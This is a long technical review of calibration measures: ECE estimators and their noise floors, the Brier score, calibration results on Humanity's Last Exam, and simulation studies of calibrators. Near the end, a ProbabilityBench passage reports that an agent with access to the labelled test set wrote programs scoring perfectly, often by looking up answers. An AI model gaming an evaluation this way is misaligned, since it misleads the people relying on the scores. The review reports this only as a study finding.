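*V-ECE* proves that the absolute gap between prediction and event probability has no unbiased estimator, even in the simplest setting. If *m* cases share a prediction *f* and an event probability *p*, the expected value of any estimator based on their outcomes is a polynomial in *p*. Polynomials are smooth, but the absolute gap |*f* − *p*| has a corner at *p* = *f*, so no polynomial can match it everywhere. The squared gap is itself a polynomial, and it has an unbiased estimator whenever there are at least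 two cases.

Kumar and colleagues propose a heuristic correction for ECE. They treat the observed frequencies as the true ones, simulate new frequencies around them, measure how much ECE rises, and subtract that rise from the original ECE. The correction is too small when the classifier is well calibrated, because the observed gaps it starts from already contain noise. With a noise floor of 0.040 for ECE, a calibrated classifier would still have an average ECE of about 0.023 after the correction.

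The correction still clearly improved the estimates in their experiments. They measured the ECE of a recalibrated ImageNet classifier on 47,000 images, then drew smaller samples from those images 1,000 times and compared the estimates with the full-sample value. The corrected estimates were much closer to that value than the uncorrected ones, especially with small samples or with 100 bins instead of 15.

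### How much data the correction saves

Kumar and colleagues also prove that the correction for squared gaps reduces the data needed to estimate a classifier's squared calibration error to within half of its true value. Their result assumes that the classifier gives *B* different predictions, none of them too rarely.

- Without the correction, each bin adds an upward bias of order 1/*n* to the total, where *n* is the number of test cases. These biases all have the same sign, so they add up to order *B*/*n*. The number of cases needed grows in proportion to *B*.
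- With the correction, each bin contributes a random error of order 1/*n* that may be positive or negative. These errors partly cancel, and their sum is of order √*B*/*n*. The number of cases needed grows in proportion to √*B*.

(Both statements ignore logarithmic factors.) Going from 1 bin to 100 therefore multiplies the data requirement by about 100 without the correction and by about 10 with it. The correction has this advantage when a rough estimate is enough. For a very precise estimate, the error of both methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

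The estimator someone uses can affect which model they choose. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the task was to find the recalibrated model with the best Brier score among those whose calibration error was confidently below 1.5 percent. The corrected estimator allowed a model with 100 bins, while the uncorrected one allowed only 15, which gave a Brier score 13 percent higher.

### Comparing estimators when the true error is known

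To find out which estimator has the least bias, Roelofs and colleagues built simulations from the outputs of ten image classifiers, covering four types of neural network and three image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). For each classifier, they fitted one curve to the distribution of its confidence and another to its accuracy at each level of confidence. The two curves determine the true calibration error. They then drew 1,000 simulated test sets of each size and subtracted the true error from the average estimate to get each estimator's bias. They squared the gaps between confidence and accuracy, and used 15 bins for estimators with a fixed number of bins.

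The simulations approximate the real classifiers. The average binned error in the simulated data differed from that in the real data by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points.

Bins with equal numbers of cases consistently gave less bias than bins of equal width. The classifiers were usually very confident, so most cases fell into the top equal-width bin and the lower bins were nearly empty.

They also proposed a new estimator, the monotone sweep, which chooses the number of bins from the data:

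1. Start with two bins holding equal numbers of cases.
2. Increase the number of bins by one at a time, as long as the observed frequencies never fall from one bin to the next.
3. When they do fall, go back to the previous number of bins and compute the calibration error.

The six cases used earlier to illustrate CORP have outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1 in order of prediction. If they are split into two equal bins, the outcome frequencies are 1/3 and 2/3, which rise. With three bins, the frequencies are 1/2, 0 and 1, which fall from the first bin to the second, so the sweep stops at two bins. The reasoning is that a reasonable classifier's accuracy should not fall as its confidence rises, so a fall suggests that the bins are too small.

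With bins of equal size, the sweep had a mean absolute bias of 0.347 percentage points, compared with 0.504 for the estimator that subtracts the noise. But the ranking reversed when the simulated classifiers were perfectly calibrated. In a simulation with evenly spread predictions, the best number of bins for a calibrated classifier was four or fewer, and the sweep chose too many. The comparison favours the sweep somewhat, because all the fitted accuracy curves rise with confidence, as it assumes.

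Roelofs and colleagues then examined how the size of the test set affects how well miscalibration can be detected. They allowed a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and used evenly spread predictions. They needed more than 10,000 cases to detect an error of 2 percent, even with the sweep. With fewer than 500 cases, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 percent.

The other was the choice between three recalibration methods for each of the ten classifiers. Choosing by the standard measure gave the best method for three classifiers, and choosing by the sweep gave it for seven, as judged by the error computed from curves fitted to the real data. The seven included all three of the standard measure's correct choices, but ten classifiers are too few to show how large the sweep's advantage is in general.

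### Estimating only the sign of each gap

The estimator in *V-ECE* avoids the noise floor by using separate cases to decide the direction of each gap and to measure its size. It first fits a recalibration method to part of the test set. For each remaining case, it sets *s* to +1 if the recalibrated probability is above *f* and to −1 if it is below. The estimate is

average of *s*(*y* − *f*)

The expected contribution of a case is the absolute gap |*f* − *c(f)*| if *s* has the right sign, and minus that amount if it has the wrong sign. The expected value of the estimate is therefore never above the true ECE, and equals it if every sign is right. Ordinary binned ECE corresponds to choosing the sign in each bin with the same outcomes used to measure the gap. Binned ECE has a noise floor because that choice always makes the contribution positive.

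The recalibrated probabilities can be quite wrong without affecting the estimate. The stretched predictor gives 0.1 and 0.9 when the frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8. A poor recalibration method might move these predictions to 0.4 and 0.6, which is too far but in the right direction, so the estimate is still exactly 0.1. The corresponding method for squared gaps measures how much recalibration improves the Brier score. Here the score worsens from 0.17 to 0.20, so the estimate is −0.03 when the correct value is 0.01.

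Wrong signs also tend to be cheap. They are most likely where the gap is small, and there they make little difference.

By default, the method recalibrates by combining a simple scaling method with decision trees, and it uses five-fold cross-validation so that every case contributes to the estimate. *V-ECE* tests it on 176 binary classifiers (eight models on each of 22 datasets), with 915 to 10,177 test cases. The paper trains a separate model to estimate how often the event happened at each prediction, then draws new outcomes from those probabilities so that the true probabilities are known.

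Most estimators fitted and evaluated on the same cases overestimated ECE in 69 to 98 percent of the simulated test sets, compared with 13 to 34 percent for the versions of the new estimator. The new estimator's default version was about as accurate as ordinary ECE with 15 equal-sized bins, and slightly less accurate than a version using a simpler recalibration method. For squared calibration error, the default version was more accurate than the noise-subtracting estimator.

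However, the estimates were often well below the true values. The median ratio of the estimate to the true value was 0.84 for ECE but only 0.37 for squared calibration error. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence of good calibration, particularly for squared calibration error. Many of the classifiers were also well calibrated, with a median true ECE of 0.012, so the results are weaker evidence about badly calibrated ones. Estimators that used the same cases twice did better at ranking the eight models on each dataset by ECE.

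### Which measures stay stable as data grow

Lane lists dependence on sample size as a weakness of ECE, which falls as the number of cases grows even when the model's calibration is fixed. The review also describes how other researchers compared the root Brier score with binned, kernel and cumulative measures. In their comparison, only the root Brier score and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov metric stayed consistent across different amounts of data.

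The root Brier score is stable across test set sizes because it is the square root of an ordinary average. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) uses it as an upper bound on RMS calibration error. The bound holds because refinement is never negative. It is close when the classifier is highly accurate but can otherwise be very loose. For the exact predictor, the bound is 0.4 and the true RMS calibration error is 0.

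The Kolmogorov–Smirnov metric needs no bins. With the cases sorted by prediction, it is the largest absolute value that the running total of *y* − *f* reaches, divided by the number of cases. Chance gaps of opposite sign can cancel in the running total, which keeps the noise low.

Noise still raises this metric above zero. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show that for a calibrated classifier and a large test set, the metric averages about 1.25 times the standard deviation of the final total. With predictions near 0.5, the average is about 0.063 for 100 cases, 0.020 for 1,000 and 0.006 for 10,000. A classifier with a small calibration error will therefore appear better calibrated as the test set grows.

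## How the strength of the classifier moves each measure

Two equally well-calibrated classifiers can get different values on the same measure because one of them separates events from non-events better. This happens with the Brier score even when data is unlimited. It happens with ECE and RMS calibration error in small test sets, because a stronger classifier has a lower noise floor. With any amount of data, the same distortion of the true probabilities produces larger gaps at some classifier strengths than at others.

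### Perfect predictors of different strength

Suppose a predictor always gives the true probability *q*, and the base rate is 0.5. Its Brier score is the average of *q*(1 − *q*), which depends only on how widely the true probabilities are spread. The Beta(*a*, *a*) distributions are a convenient way to vary the spread. When *a* is large, most probabilities are near 0.5. When *a* is 1, they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and when *a* is small, most are near 0 or 1. The variance of *q* is 1/(4(2*a* + 1)), so

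Brier score = average of *q* − average of *q*² = 1/2 − (1/4 + 1/(4(2*a* + 1))) = *a*/(2(2*a* + 1))

Three values of *a* give these results for a perfect predictor:

| *a* | True probabilities | AUC | Brier score | RMS noise floor, 100 cases per bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Mostly near 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.227 | 0.048 |
| 1 | Spread evenly | 0.83 | 0.167 | 0.041 |
| 0.1 | Mostly near 0 or 1 | 0.99 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

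(With a base rate of 0.5, a perfect predictor's AUC is 0.5 plus the average distance between the true probabilities of two random cases.)

All three predictors are perfect, but their Brier scores differ by a factor of more than five. These differences are large enough to hide severe miscalibration. If every prediction of the strongest classifier were wrong by 40 percentage points, its score would be 0.042 + 0.16 = 0.202, still better than the 0.227 of the perfect predictor with *a* = 5.

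The noise floor falls for the same reason as the Brier score. Chance adds *q*(1 − *q*)/*m* to the squared gap in a bin of *m* cases, so the floor for RMS calibration error is √(*B*/*m*), where *B* is the perfect predictor's Brier score. With 100 cases per bin and no correction for this noise, an analyst would conclude that the strongest of the three predictors was the best calibrated.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes this problem for the ECE of image classifiers. Suppose two classifiers are perfectly calibrated, one with confidence near 0.70 and the other near 0.95. With 100 cases per bin, the first has an ECE of about 0.037 and the second about 0.017. Accurate models have another advantage, according to the paper, because their confidence tends to vary more closely with whether they are right. Some of the chance variation in a bin's accuracy is then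 matched by variation in its average confidence, which cancels out in the gap between them. The bias also grows with the number of bins, so changing the bins can change which model looks better calibrated.

Subtracting the noise from the squared gaps removes this advantage.

### One distortion at three strengths

More data or a better estimator cannot remove the other effect of strength. Suppose half of the cases have a positive true logit and half have the same logit with a minus sign, and an overconfident model doubles every logit. With unlimited data, the results at three strengths are:

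| True logits | True probabilities | Predictions | ECE and RMS calibration error | Calibration slope | Root Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.2 | 0.450 and 0.550 | 0.401 and 0.599 | 0.049 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| ±2 | 0.119 and 0.881 | 0.018 and 0.982 | 0.101 | 0.5 | 0.339 |
| ±5 | 0.0067 and 0.9933 | 0.00005 and 0.99995 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.082 |

ECE and RMS calibration error are equal here because both halves have a gap of the same size. The gap is small in the first row because doubling a logit of 0.2 changes it by only 0.2. It is also small in the last row because logits of 5 and 10 both correspond to probabilities close to 1. The gap is largest, at 0.150, when the true logits are about ±1.06, which correspond to true probabilities of about 0.26 and 0.74.

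A model's ECE can therefore get worse when the model becomes more informative. Suppose a model doubles the true logits, and a hospital adds a blood test that moves those logits from ±0.2 to ±2. The model's ECE rises from 0.049 to 0.101, although it still exaggerates by the same factor and its predictions are far more useful. If an even better test then moves the true logits to ±5, ECE falls to 0.007, even though the model still doubles them.

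Whether the slope or the gap is more informative depends on how people use the predictions. With the strongest classifier, a doctor who treats patients above a 10 percent risk makes the same decisions as with the true probabilities, so the tiny gap describes the harm fairly. But an insurer who based premiums on the model would charge the low half too little by a factor of nearly 150, because the model gives them a risk of about 1 in 22,000 and the event happens to about 1 in 149. The slope of 0.5 reveals this error, which is easy to miss from an ECE of 0.007.

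### The effect of the base rate

The base rate has a similar effect. Suppose a model gives everyone the same probability and its odds are twice the true odds:

| Base rate | Prediction | ECE and RMS calibration error | Calibration intercept | RMS noise floor, 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.167 | −0.69 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.182 | 0.082 | −0.69 | 0.030 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.010 | −0.69 | 0.010 |

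The intercept is the same each time because doubling the odds always adds 0.69 to the logit. The gap shrinks from 17 percentage points to one. The noise floor falls too, but at a base rate of 0.01 it is as large as the gap, so 100 cases are far too few to detect that the model predicts twice as many events as occur.

### What should a calibration measure be independent of?

Researchers disagree about which of these dependencies matter. In *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, Sebastian Gruber and Florian Buettner are mainly concerned with dependence on the size of the test set, and they favour the root Brier score. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) also want a measure that doesn't depend on discrimination or the base rate, and they reject the Brier score as a pure measure of calibration.

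Gruber and Buettner measured how much recalibration appeared to improve neural networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using test sets of different sizes. The common calibration measures could substantially overestimate or underestimate the improvement, and only the root Brier score gave a stable estimate at every size.

Noise can make the reduction in ECE from recalibration look smaller than it is, because it inflates small gaps more than large ones. With 100 cases per bin and predictions near 0.5, recalibration that reduces ECE from 0.10 to 0.02 would appear to reduce it by 0.058 instead of 0.08.

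They also object to measures that can miss miscalibration entirely. For classifiers with several classes, they prove that ECE and several other common measures can all be zero while the full set of probabilities is far from calibrated. With ten classes, the RMS distance between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies can still be at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.41. They argue that an upper bound on the error is safer than a lower bound in sensitive applications, and the root Brier score provides an upper bound.

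The formulas support their method for comparing a classifier before and after recalibration. If recalibration never gives the same value to cases that had different predictions, refinement doesn't change, so the Brier score falls by exactly as much as the squared calibration error. In the example above, both fall by 0.10² − 0.02² = 0.0096, whatever the strength of the classifier.

If we take the square root of the Brier score, the improvement from a given recalibration depends on the classifier's refinement. The same recalibration lowers the root Brier score by 0.010 when the refinement is 0.227 and by 0.022 when it is 0.042. An analyst comparing improvements across classifiers should therefore use the Brier score without the root.

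The upper bound gets close to the calibration error as accuracy approaches 100 percent, but the calibration error may shrink faster than the gap between them. In the logit example, the bound exceeds the true RMS calibration error by 0.45 at the weakest level and by only 0.075 at the strongest, but its ratio to the true error rises from about 10 to about 12. At the strongest level, the bound is 0.082 and the true error is 0.007, so the bound is correct but gives little information about how well calibrated the classifier is.

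Petersen and colleagues have a different use in mind, which is checking whether a risk model serves different groups of people equally well. They set out three requirements for the measures:

- A calibration measure should not depend on discrimination, and a discrimination measure should not depend on calibration.
- The expected value should not depend on the size of the test set.
- Comparisons between groups with different base rates should be meaningful.

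The root Brier score is unsuitable for comparing a model's calibration between groups. A perfect model would score 0.48 in a group whose true probabilities follow Beta(5,5) and 0.20 in one where they follow Beta(0.1,0.1), so it would wrongly seem much worse calibrated for the first group.

Uncorrected binned measures also fail, because groups differ in size. With 15 equal-sized bins and probabilities near 0.5, sampling noise alone gives a perfectly calibrated model an RMS calibration error of about 0.19 in a group of 100 people and 0.04 in a group of 2,000. Minority groups would therefore routinely seem to get worse-calibrated predictions.

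Petersen and colleagues therefore combine the noise-subtracting estimator of Kumar and colleagues with a search similar to the monotone sweep, requiring at least ten cases in each bin. They tested the combination on simulated predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one simulation the true risk equalled the prediction, and in the other it was the square of the prediction, which gives a true ECE of 0.167 and a true RMS calibration error of 0.183. Over 100 repetitions of each experiment, the combination did better than every other measure they compared.

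A model that predicts slightly below 0.5 for every non-event and slightly above 0.5 for every event discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because every prediction is off by almost 0.5. Equal-width bins can hide this error by putting both groups of predictions in one bin, but two bins with equal numbers of cases would reveal it.

The corrected RMS error meets the first and third requirements if "the same miscalibration" means the same error in probability, but not if it means the same change to the logits or odds. If two groups' predictions are all wrong by five percentage points, the measure gives 0.05 for both, whatever their AUCs and base rates. But if the model doubles the logits in both groups, the measure can give 0.101 for one group and 0.007 for the other. If it doubles the odds, the group with the lower base rate appears better calibrated. The calibration slope and intercept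 treat the groups equally when the logits or odds are doubled, but not when every prediction is wrong by five points. No measure can do both, because a fixed gap in probability and a fixed change in logits are different errors.

The corrected RMS error is still the better choice for comparing calibration between groups, because it averages close to zero for a calibrated model of any strength, but it should be reported with the slope and intercept. Petersen and colleagues suggest the intercept as an additional measure and always show reliability diagrams. They do not recommend particular measures for every application.

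Their two case studies show how much data a group comparison needs. The first predicts whether young people in Catalonia will reoffend within five years, using 4,652 cases, a fifth of them in the test set. Overall, the AUC was above 0.7 and the corrected RMS error was below 0.05, but many of the 41 groups were so small that almost no statement about fairness was possible. The second predicts depression from national registry data, with about 240,000 people for validation and testing, and covers only groups with at least 2,000 people in the test set. These groups were large enough to show differences in both calibration and AUC. Some were clearly better calibrated than others, and AUCs ranged from 0.6 to 0.75.

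On average, the squared-error estimate from *V-ECE* does not exceed the true squared calibration error, so an analyst can use it as a lower bound alongside Gruber and Buettner's upper bound, the Brier score. The gap between the two is wide unless the classifier is very accurate.

### A current case: Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions for language models. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 contributors and describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Models give each answer with a confidence from 0 to 100 percent. The benchmark reports accuracy and an RMS calibration error based on these confidences.

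The model predicts whether its own answer is correct, so the base rate is its accuracy. If the model learns more about chemistry, the base rate changes, and its calibration error can change even if its way of stating confidence stays the same.

The table compares the top two entries on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in November 2026 with four named models. The figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5 are from the benchmark's paper, and those for GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are from Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*. All values are percentages.

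| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | 100 minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 53.6 |
| Second place | 46.5 | 20 | 53.5 |
| First place | 54.8 | 39 | 45.2 |

The last column is roughly the error a model would get if its confidence were 1 for every answer. The gap in each bin would then be 1 minus the accuracy in that bin, and the average gap would be 1 minus the overall accuracy. Because every answer would have the same confidence, sorting by confidence could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy would differ between bins only by chance, so the RMS error would be close to the average gap.

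Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, published average confidence next to accuracy, which makes the effect easy to see. They also tested the models on GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems:

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Average confidence | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0 | 93 | 83 |
| o1 | GSM8k | 96.4 | 100 | 4 |
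| o3 | Humanity's Last Exam | 20.3 | 55 | 34 |
| o3 | GSM8k | 96.7 | 84 | 24 |

o1's average confidence differed by only 7 points between the two tests, but its calibration error differed by 79. On GSM8k alone it would look like a well-calibrated model, although it gave nearly every answer a confidence of 100 percent. It looks calibrated there mainly because the questions are easy.

The same arithmetic affects comparisons over time. The calibration error fell by 50 points from GPT-4o to the model now in first place, while the error for a model that is always certain fell by 52. Higher accuracy alone could explain the whole fall, so the fall is not evidence that models have become better at recognising their own mistakes.

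Comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with the second-place model is more informative because their accuracies are almost identical. Gemini's error is 51, close to what it would get by always being certain, and the other model's is 20. Accuracy cannot explain the 31-point difference, so the two models must differ in how they state confidence.

Even so, an error of 20 does not prove that the second-place model states higher confidence for its right answers than for its wrong ones. A model with 46.5 percent accuracy could state a confidence of 46.5 percent for every answer and get an error of only about 5, all of it noise. Han and colleagues point out that stating lower confidence reduces the error when accuracy is low. They compared each model with a baseline that keeps its answers but replaces its confidence with a random number between 0 and 100. The baseline's error was 45 for o1, which had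 8 percent accuracy, and 36 for o3, which had 20 percent, because the baseline's average confidence of 50 is further from 8 than from 20. o3's error of 34 was not significantly better than its baseline's. An AUC for confidence would measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### The bins behind the reported error

Scale Labs computes the error with code by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, using its default settings. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* contains a version of this calibration function. That version sorts cases by confidence and groups them into bins of 100, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for image classifiers, and puts any leftover cases in the last bin.

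With 100 questions per bin, the noise floor is at most 5 percentage points, and at GPT-4o's accuracy it is under 2. Noise also has little effect on errors as large as the reported ones. Removing it lowers the second-place model's error from 20 to about 19.4 and Gemini's from 51 to about 50.8.

The code's loop over the bins also stops before the last one, so it leaves out the 100 most confident answers but still divides by the total number of answers. With 2,500 questions, the sum covers only 24 of the 25 bins. If every bin has the same gap, the result is √(24/25), or about 0.98, times the correct value.

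The published results suggest that the benchmark's code does the same. RMS calibration error cannot be smaller than the absolute mean bias, yet o1's reported error was 83 points when its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 85. Multiplying 85 by 0.98 gives about 83. The effect is small for models that are overconfident throughout, but it would matter more for a model whose errors were concentrated in its most confident answers, which users are most likely to trust.

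### When the direction of the error is clear

RMS calibration error does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but a large error combined with low accuracy can rule out underconfidence as the main cause. Confidence cannot go below 0, so a model's underconfidence in a bin cannot exceed its accuracy in that bin. GPT-4o was right 2.7 percent of the time, so its error of 89 percent has to come almost entirely from overconfidence.

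If accuracy is similar in every bin, any error larger than the overall accuracy must include some overconfidence. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both have errors that large. If accuracy may differ greatly between bins, the error has to exceed the square root of the accuracy to show overconfidence, because the average of the squared accuracies is never more than the average accuracy. GPT-4o's error is still well above this threshold, which is 0.16 for its accuracy of 0.027. GPT-5's error of 0.50 is just below its threshold of 0.503, and Gemini's error is well below its threshold.

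The first-place model passes neither test. With an error of 39 and an accuracy of 54.8 percent, its average confidence could be about 94 percent or about 16 percent if the gap between confidence and accuracy were the same in every bin. Overconfidence is much more likely, given how earlier models behaved on the benchmark, but the two published numbers are not enough to prove it. Under the same assumption, the second-place model's average confidence could be around 66 or 26 percent.

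Language models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. o3 was overconfident by 35 points on Humanity's Last Exam and underconfident by 13 points on GSM8k. When Han and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for an explanation of the confidence score, o3's average confidence on GSM8k rose from 84 to 90 percent and its error fell from 24 to 9, with almost no change in accuracy. Publishing average confidence for every model would show whether each is overconfident or underconfident overall, because average confidence minus accuracy is the mean bias.

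Even where the direction is clear, the size of the error partly reflects how the organisers chose the questions. They tried each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. They accepted a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. A model could therefore be well calibrated on academic questions in general and still be overconfident on questions chosen because models like it failed them. This applies most strongly to models from when the benchmark launched.

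Wrong answer keys also raise the measured calibration error of confident models. According to Wikipedia, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30 percent of the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The benchmark's team partly replicated this finding. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18 percent of the questions, so up to about 5 percent of the whole benchmark could be affected. If 5 percent of the answer key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly and with full confidence would have a measured calibration error of about 5 percentage points.

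## Simulations in which the true probability is known

Simulations allow the RMSE relative to the true probability *q* to be compared with the Brier score on the same cases. Many simulations test calibrators, which are functions that turn a classifier's raw scores, on any scale, into probabilities.

### From two score distributions to a true probability

A typical simulation goes as follows:

1. Choose a distribution of scores for events, another for non-events, and a base rate π.
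2. Compute the true probability at each score *s* by Bayes' rule, *q*(*s*) = π*d*₁(*s*) / (π*d*₁(*s*) + (1 − π)*d*₀(*s*)), where *d*₁ and *d*₀ are the heights of the event and non-event distributions at that score.
3. Draw *n* training cases from each distribution and fit the calibrator to their scores and outcomes.
4. Draw new cases and compute the calibrator's RMSE to *q* and its Brier score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and average the results.

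Chen and colleagues, in their 2016 study of medical classifiers, used two pairs of distributions, each with an AUC of about 0.80. In one pair, the scores of healthy patients follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of diseased patients follow one centred on 1.2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the two groups are equally common, Bayes' rule reduces to

logit of *q* = 1.2*s* − 0.72

A score of 0 then means a 33 percent probability of disease, and a score of 2 means 84 percent. These probabilities depend on the base rate. If only 1 percent of patients have the disease, the odds at every score are 99 times lower, and a score of 2 means about 5 percent.

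Because outcomes are random, even a calibrator that returned exactly *q* would have a Brier score of 0.1814 for this pair. For the other pair, two beta distributions between 0 and 1, this minimum is 0.1783. On new cases, a fitted calibrator's expected Brier score is the pair's minimum plus the average squared distance between the calibrator's output and *q*.

### The bias and variance of a fitted calibrator

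A calibrator fitted to a different training set would give a different probability *f* at the same score. Averaging over many training sets, its squared error at that score is

average of (*f* − *q*)² = (average *f* − *q*)² + variance of *f*

The first term is the squared bias, where the bias is the average error, over training sets, of the method's predictions at a given score. Unlike mean bias, it is a property of the fitting method rather than of one fitted classifier.

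An unbiased method can still have a large error on every training set. Suppose *q* is 0.5 at some score and a method estimates it as the share of events among 25 training cases. The estimate is right on average, but its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 / 25 = 0.01, so a typical estimate is off by 0.1. A cruder method that returns 0.55 for every training set has a bias of 0.05 and no variance, so its squared error is 0.0025, a quarter of the unbiased method's expected squared error.

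The same cancellation can affect summaries of simulation results. If a model's calibration slope is 0.5 in one simulated dataset and 2 in the next, the logarithms of the two slopes average zero, just as they would if both slopes were perfect. *To tune or not to tune*, which tests a penalised form of logistic regression on small datasets, therefore squares the logarithm of each slope before averaging. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* sets two targets for calculating how much data a model needs, one for the average slope and one for the probability of severe miscalibration.

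*In-Depth Analysis of Miscalibration In Binary Classification* (Aavola, 2025) compared five calibrators on five known relationships between score and probability, with 100 runs for each combination. Logistic regression and a related three-parameter method gave stable curves that were systematically wrong where the true relationship had a different shape. Isotonic regression had a lower average error and slightly more variance. Aavola also plotted how often each method overestimated the probability at each score, and found consistent errors in one direction that are not visible in aggregate measures.

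### Why the best calibrator can depend on the sample size

Chen and colleagues tested three calibrators with between 30 and 300 training cases per class, repeating each simulation 800 times:

- Platt's method is a logistic regression on the score, with a small adjustment against overfitting. It estimates two coefficients.
- The semi-parametric method assumes that the scores are an increasing function of a hidden variable based on two bell curves.
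- Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises.

Platt's method assumes that the logit of *q* is a linear function of the score. This is true for the bell curves, where the method had the lowest squared distance to *q* at every sample size. For the beta distributions the relationship is curved, so Platt's method stays biased however large the sample is.

With the beta distributions, Platt's method has a lower error than the semi-parametric method at 30 or 50 cases per class and a higher error at 200 or 300. In the smaller samples, variance makes up most of the error, and Platt's method has less variance. In the larger samples, both methods have little variance, and Platt's method does worse because of its bias. Chen and colleagues inferred this explanation from the total error and from the width of the confidence intervals, which they used as a stand-in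 for variability. They did not measure the bias separately.

Isotonic regression had by far the largest error for both pairs at every sample size, possibly only because 300 cases per class are too few for it. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, ran a simulation in which each class had four clusters of cases, and varied the amount of data for fitting the calibrator from 2 to 100 percent of the classifier's training set. Over 100 runs, isotonic regression did poorly with little calibration data and well with a lot. But a random forest with well-chosen settings and no calibrator got closer to the true probabilities than any of the calibrators did.

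### Testing a calibrator on its own training data

A calibrator usually gets too good a Brier score on the cases it was fitted to. Its RMSE to *q* on the same cases is hardly affected. To see why, expand the squared error around *q*:

(*f* − *y*)² = (*f* − *q*)² + (*q* − *y*)² + 2(*f* − *q*)(*q* − *y*)

On new cases the last term averages zero, because their outcomes did not influence the calibrator. On the training cases it is negative. If by chance the event happened more often than expected, *y* tends to be above *q*, and fitting pulls *f* above *q* too.

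For example, suppose 20 training cases have a true probability of 0.2 and the calibrator gives them all the observed share of events. The expected values are:

| Measure | On the training cases | On new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to *q* | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Brier score | 0.152 | 0.168 |

The Brier score of the true probabilities is 0.16, so the calibrator appears to be more accurate than the true probabilities on its training cases. The squared distance to *q* is the same in both columns because it does not involve the outcomes of the cases used for testing.

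This pattern appeared in both simulation studies. In Yousef and colleagues' experiments, the RMSE on the training data was usually equal to or slightly higher than the RMSE on new data.

More flexible calibrators follow the training outcomes more closely, so their scores are too good by more. Chen and colleagues calibrated a classifier that looks for lung nodules in CT scans, using 360 nodules and 2,314 false detections. They computed the Brier score on the training cases and by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each case with a calibrator fitted to all the others:

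| Calibrator | Training cases | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Platt's method | 0.0590 | 0.0592 |
| Semi-parametric | 0.0583 | 0.0586 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0557 | 0.0578 |

Isotonic regression scores better than the semi-parametric method by 0.0026 on the training cases but by only 0.0008 in cross-validation, so more than two-thirds of its apparent advantage came from fitting the same outcomes it was scored on.

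This problem is more extreme when an AI agent can read the test answers. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has three simulated worlds in which language models read short memos and predict an outcome, such as whether a journal will accept a paper. The simulation's rules determine the exact probability for each memo. In one experiment, an agent had access to the labelled test set while writing a prediction program. Such programs could reach perfect accuracy, often by looking up the answers. When scored against the true probabilities, which requires knowing *q*, the same predictions had a lower average accuracy than the best possible from the memos.

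### Sixteen pairs of distributions

Yousef and colleagues ran a much larger set of simulations. They used four distributions: a normal one, another symmetric one, one skewed left and one skewed right. Choosing one for events and one for non-events gave 16 pairings, which they combined with three AUC levels and ten training set sizes, from 10 to 5,120 cases per class. For each of the 480 combinations, they fitted nine calibrators 1,000 times and tested every fit on 10,000 new scores. The calibrators were three versions of logistic regression, isotonic regression, and binning with 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 bins.

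The text gives the AUC levels as 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, but a figure caption gives 0.65, 0.7 and 0.9. The values in the text are more likely to be the ones used because they are evenly spaced, and the main findings do not depend on which set is right.

Ordinary logistic regression and Platt's version did best with little data. As the training sets grew, the errors of all nine methods fell and became almost equal, with binning's slightly lower than the rest. The best number of bins increased with sample size. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) calls the error from merging different scores "sharpness risk" and the error from having few cases per bin "reliability risk".

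More data can make a predictor worse. Dai and colleagues measured the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true probability to the prediction, which is the logarithmic score's counterpart to squared distance from *q*. In the peer-review world, adding 50 labelled examples to the prompt reduced the divergence of Jev, a model built to output probabilities, from 0.248 to 0.203. The same examples increased the divergence of GPT-5.6 Luna, a general language model, from 0.199 to 0.411.

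In the simulations of Yousef and colleagues, the RMSE to *q* also fell as the AUC rose. This pattern cannot hold down to an AUC of 0.5, where *q* is the same for everyone and is easy to learn. Shaker and Hüllermeier moved two clouds of cases from complete separation to complete overlap in 20 steps. The distance to the true probabilities first rose and then fell, while the Brier score rose throughout, towards 0.25. ECE tended to be lowest at medium overlap, where that distance was near its peak.

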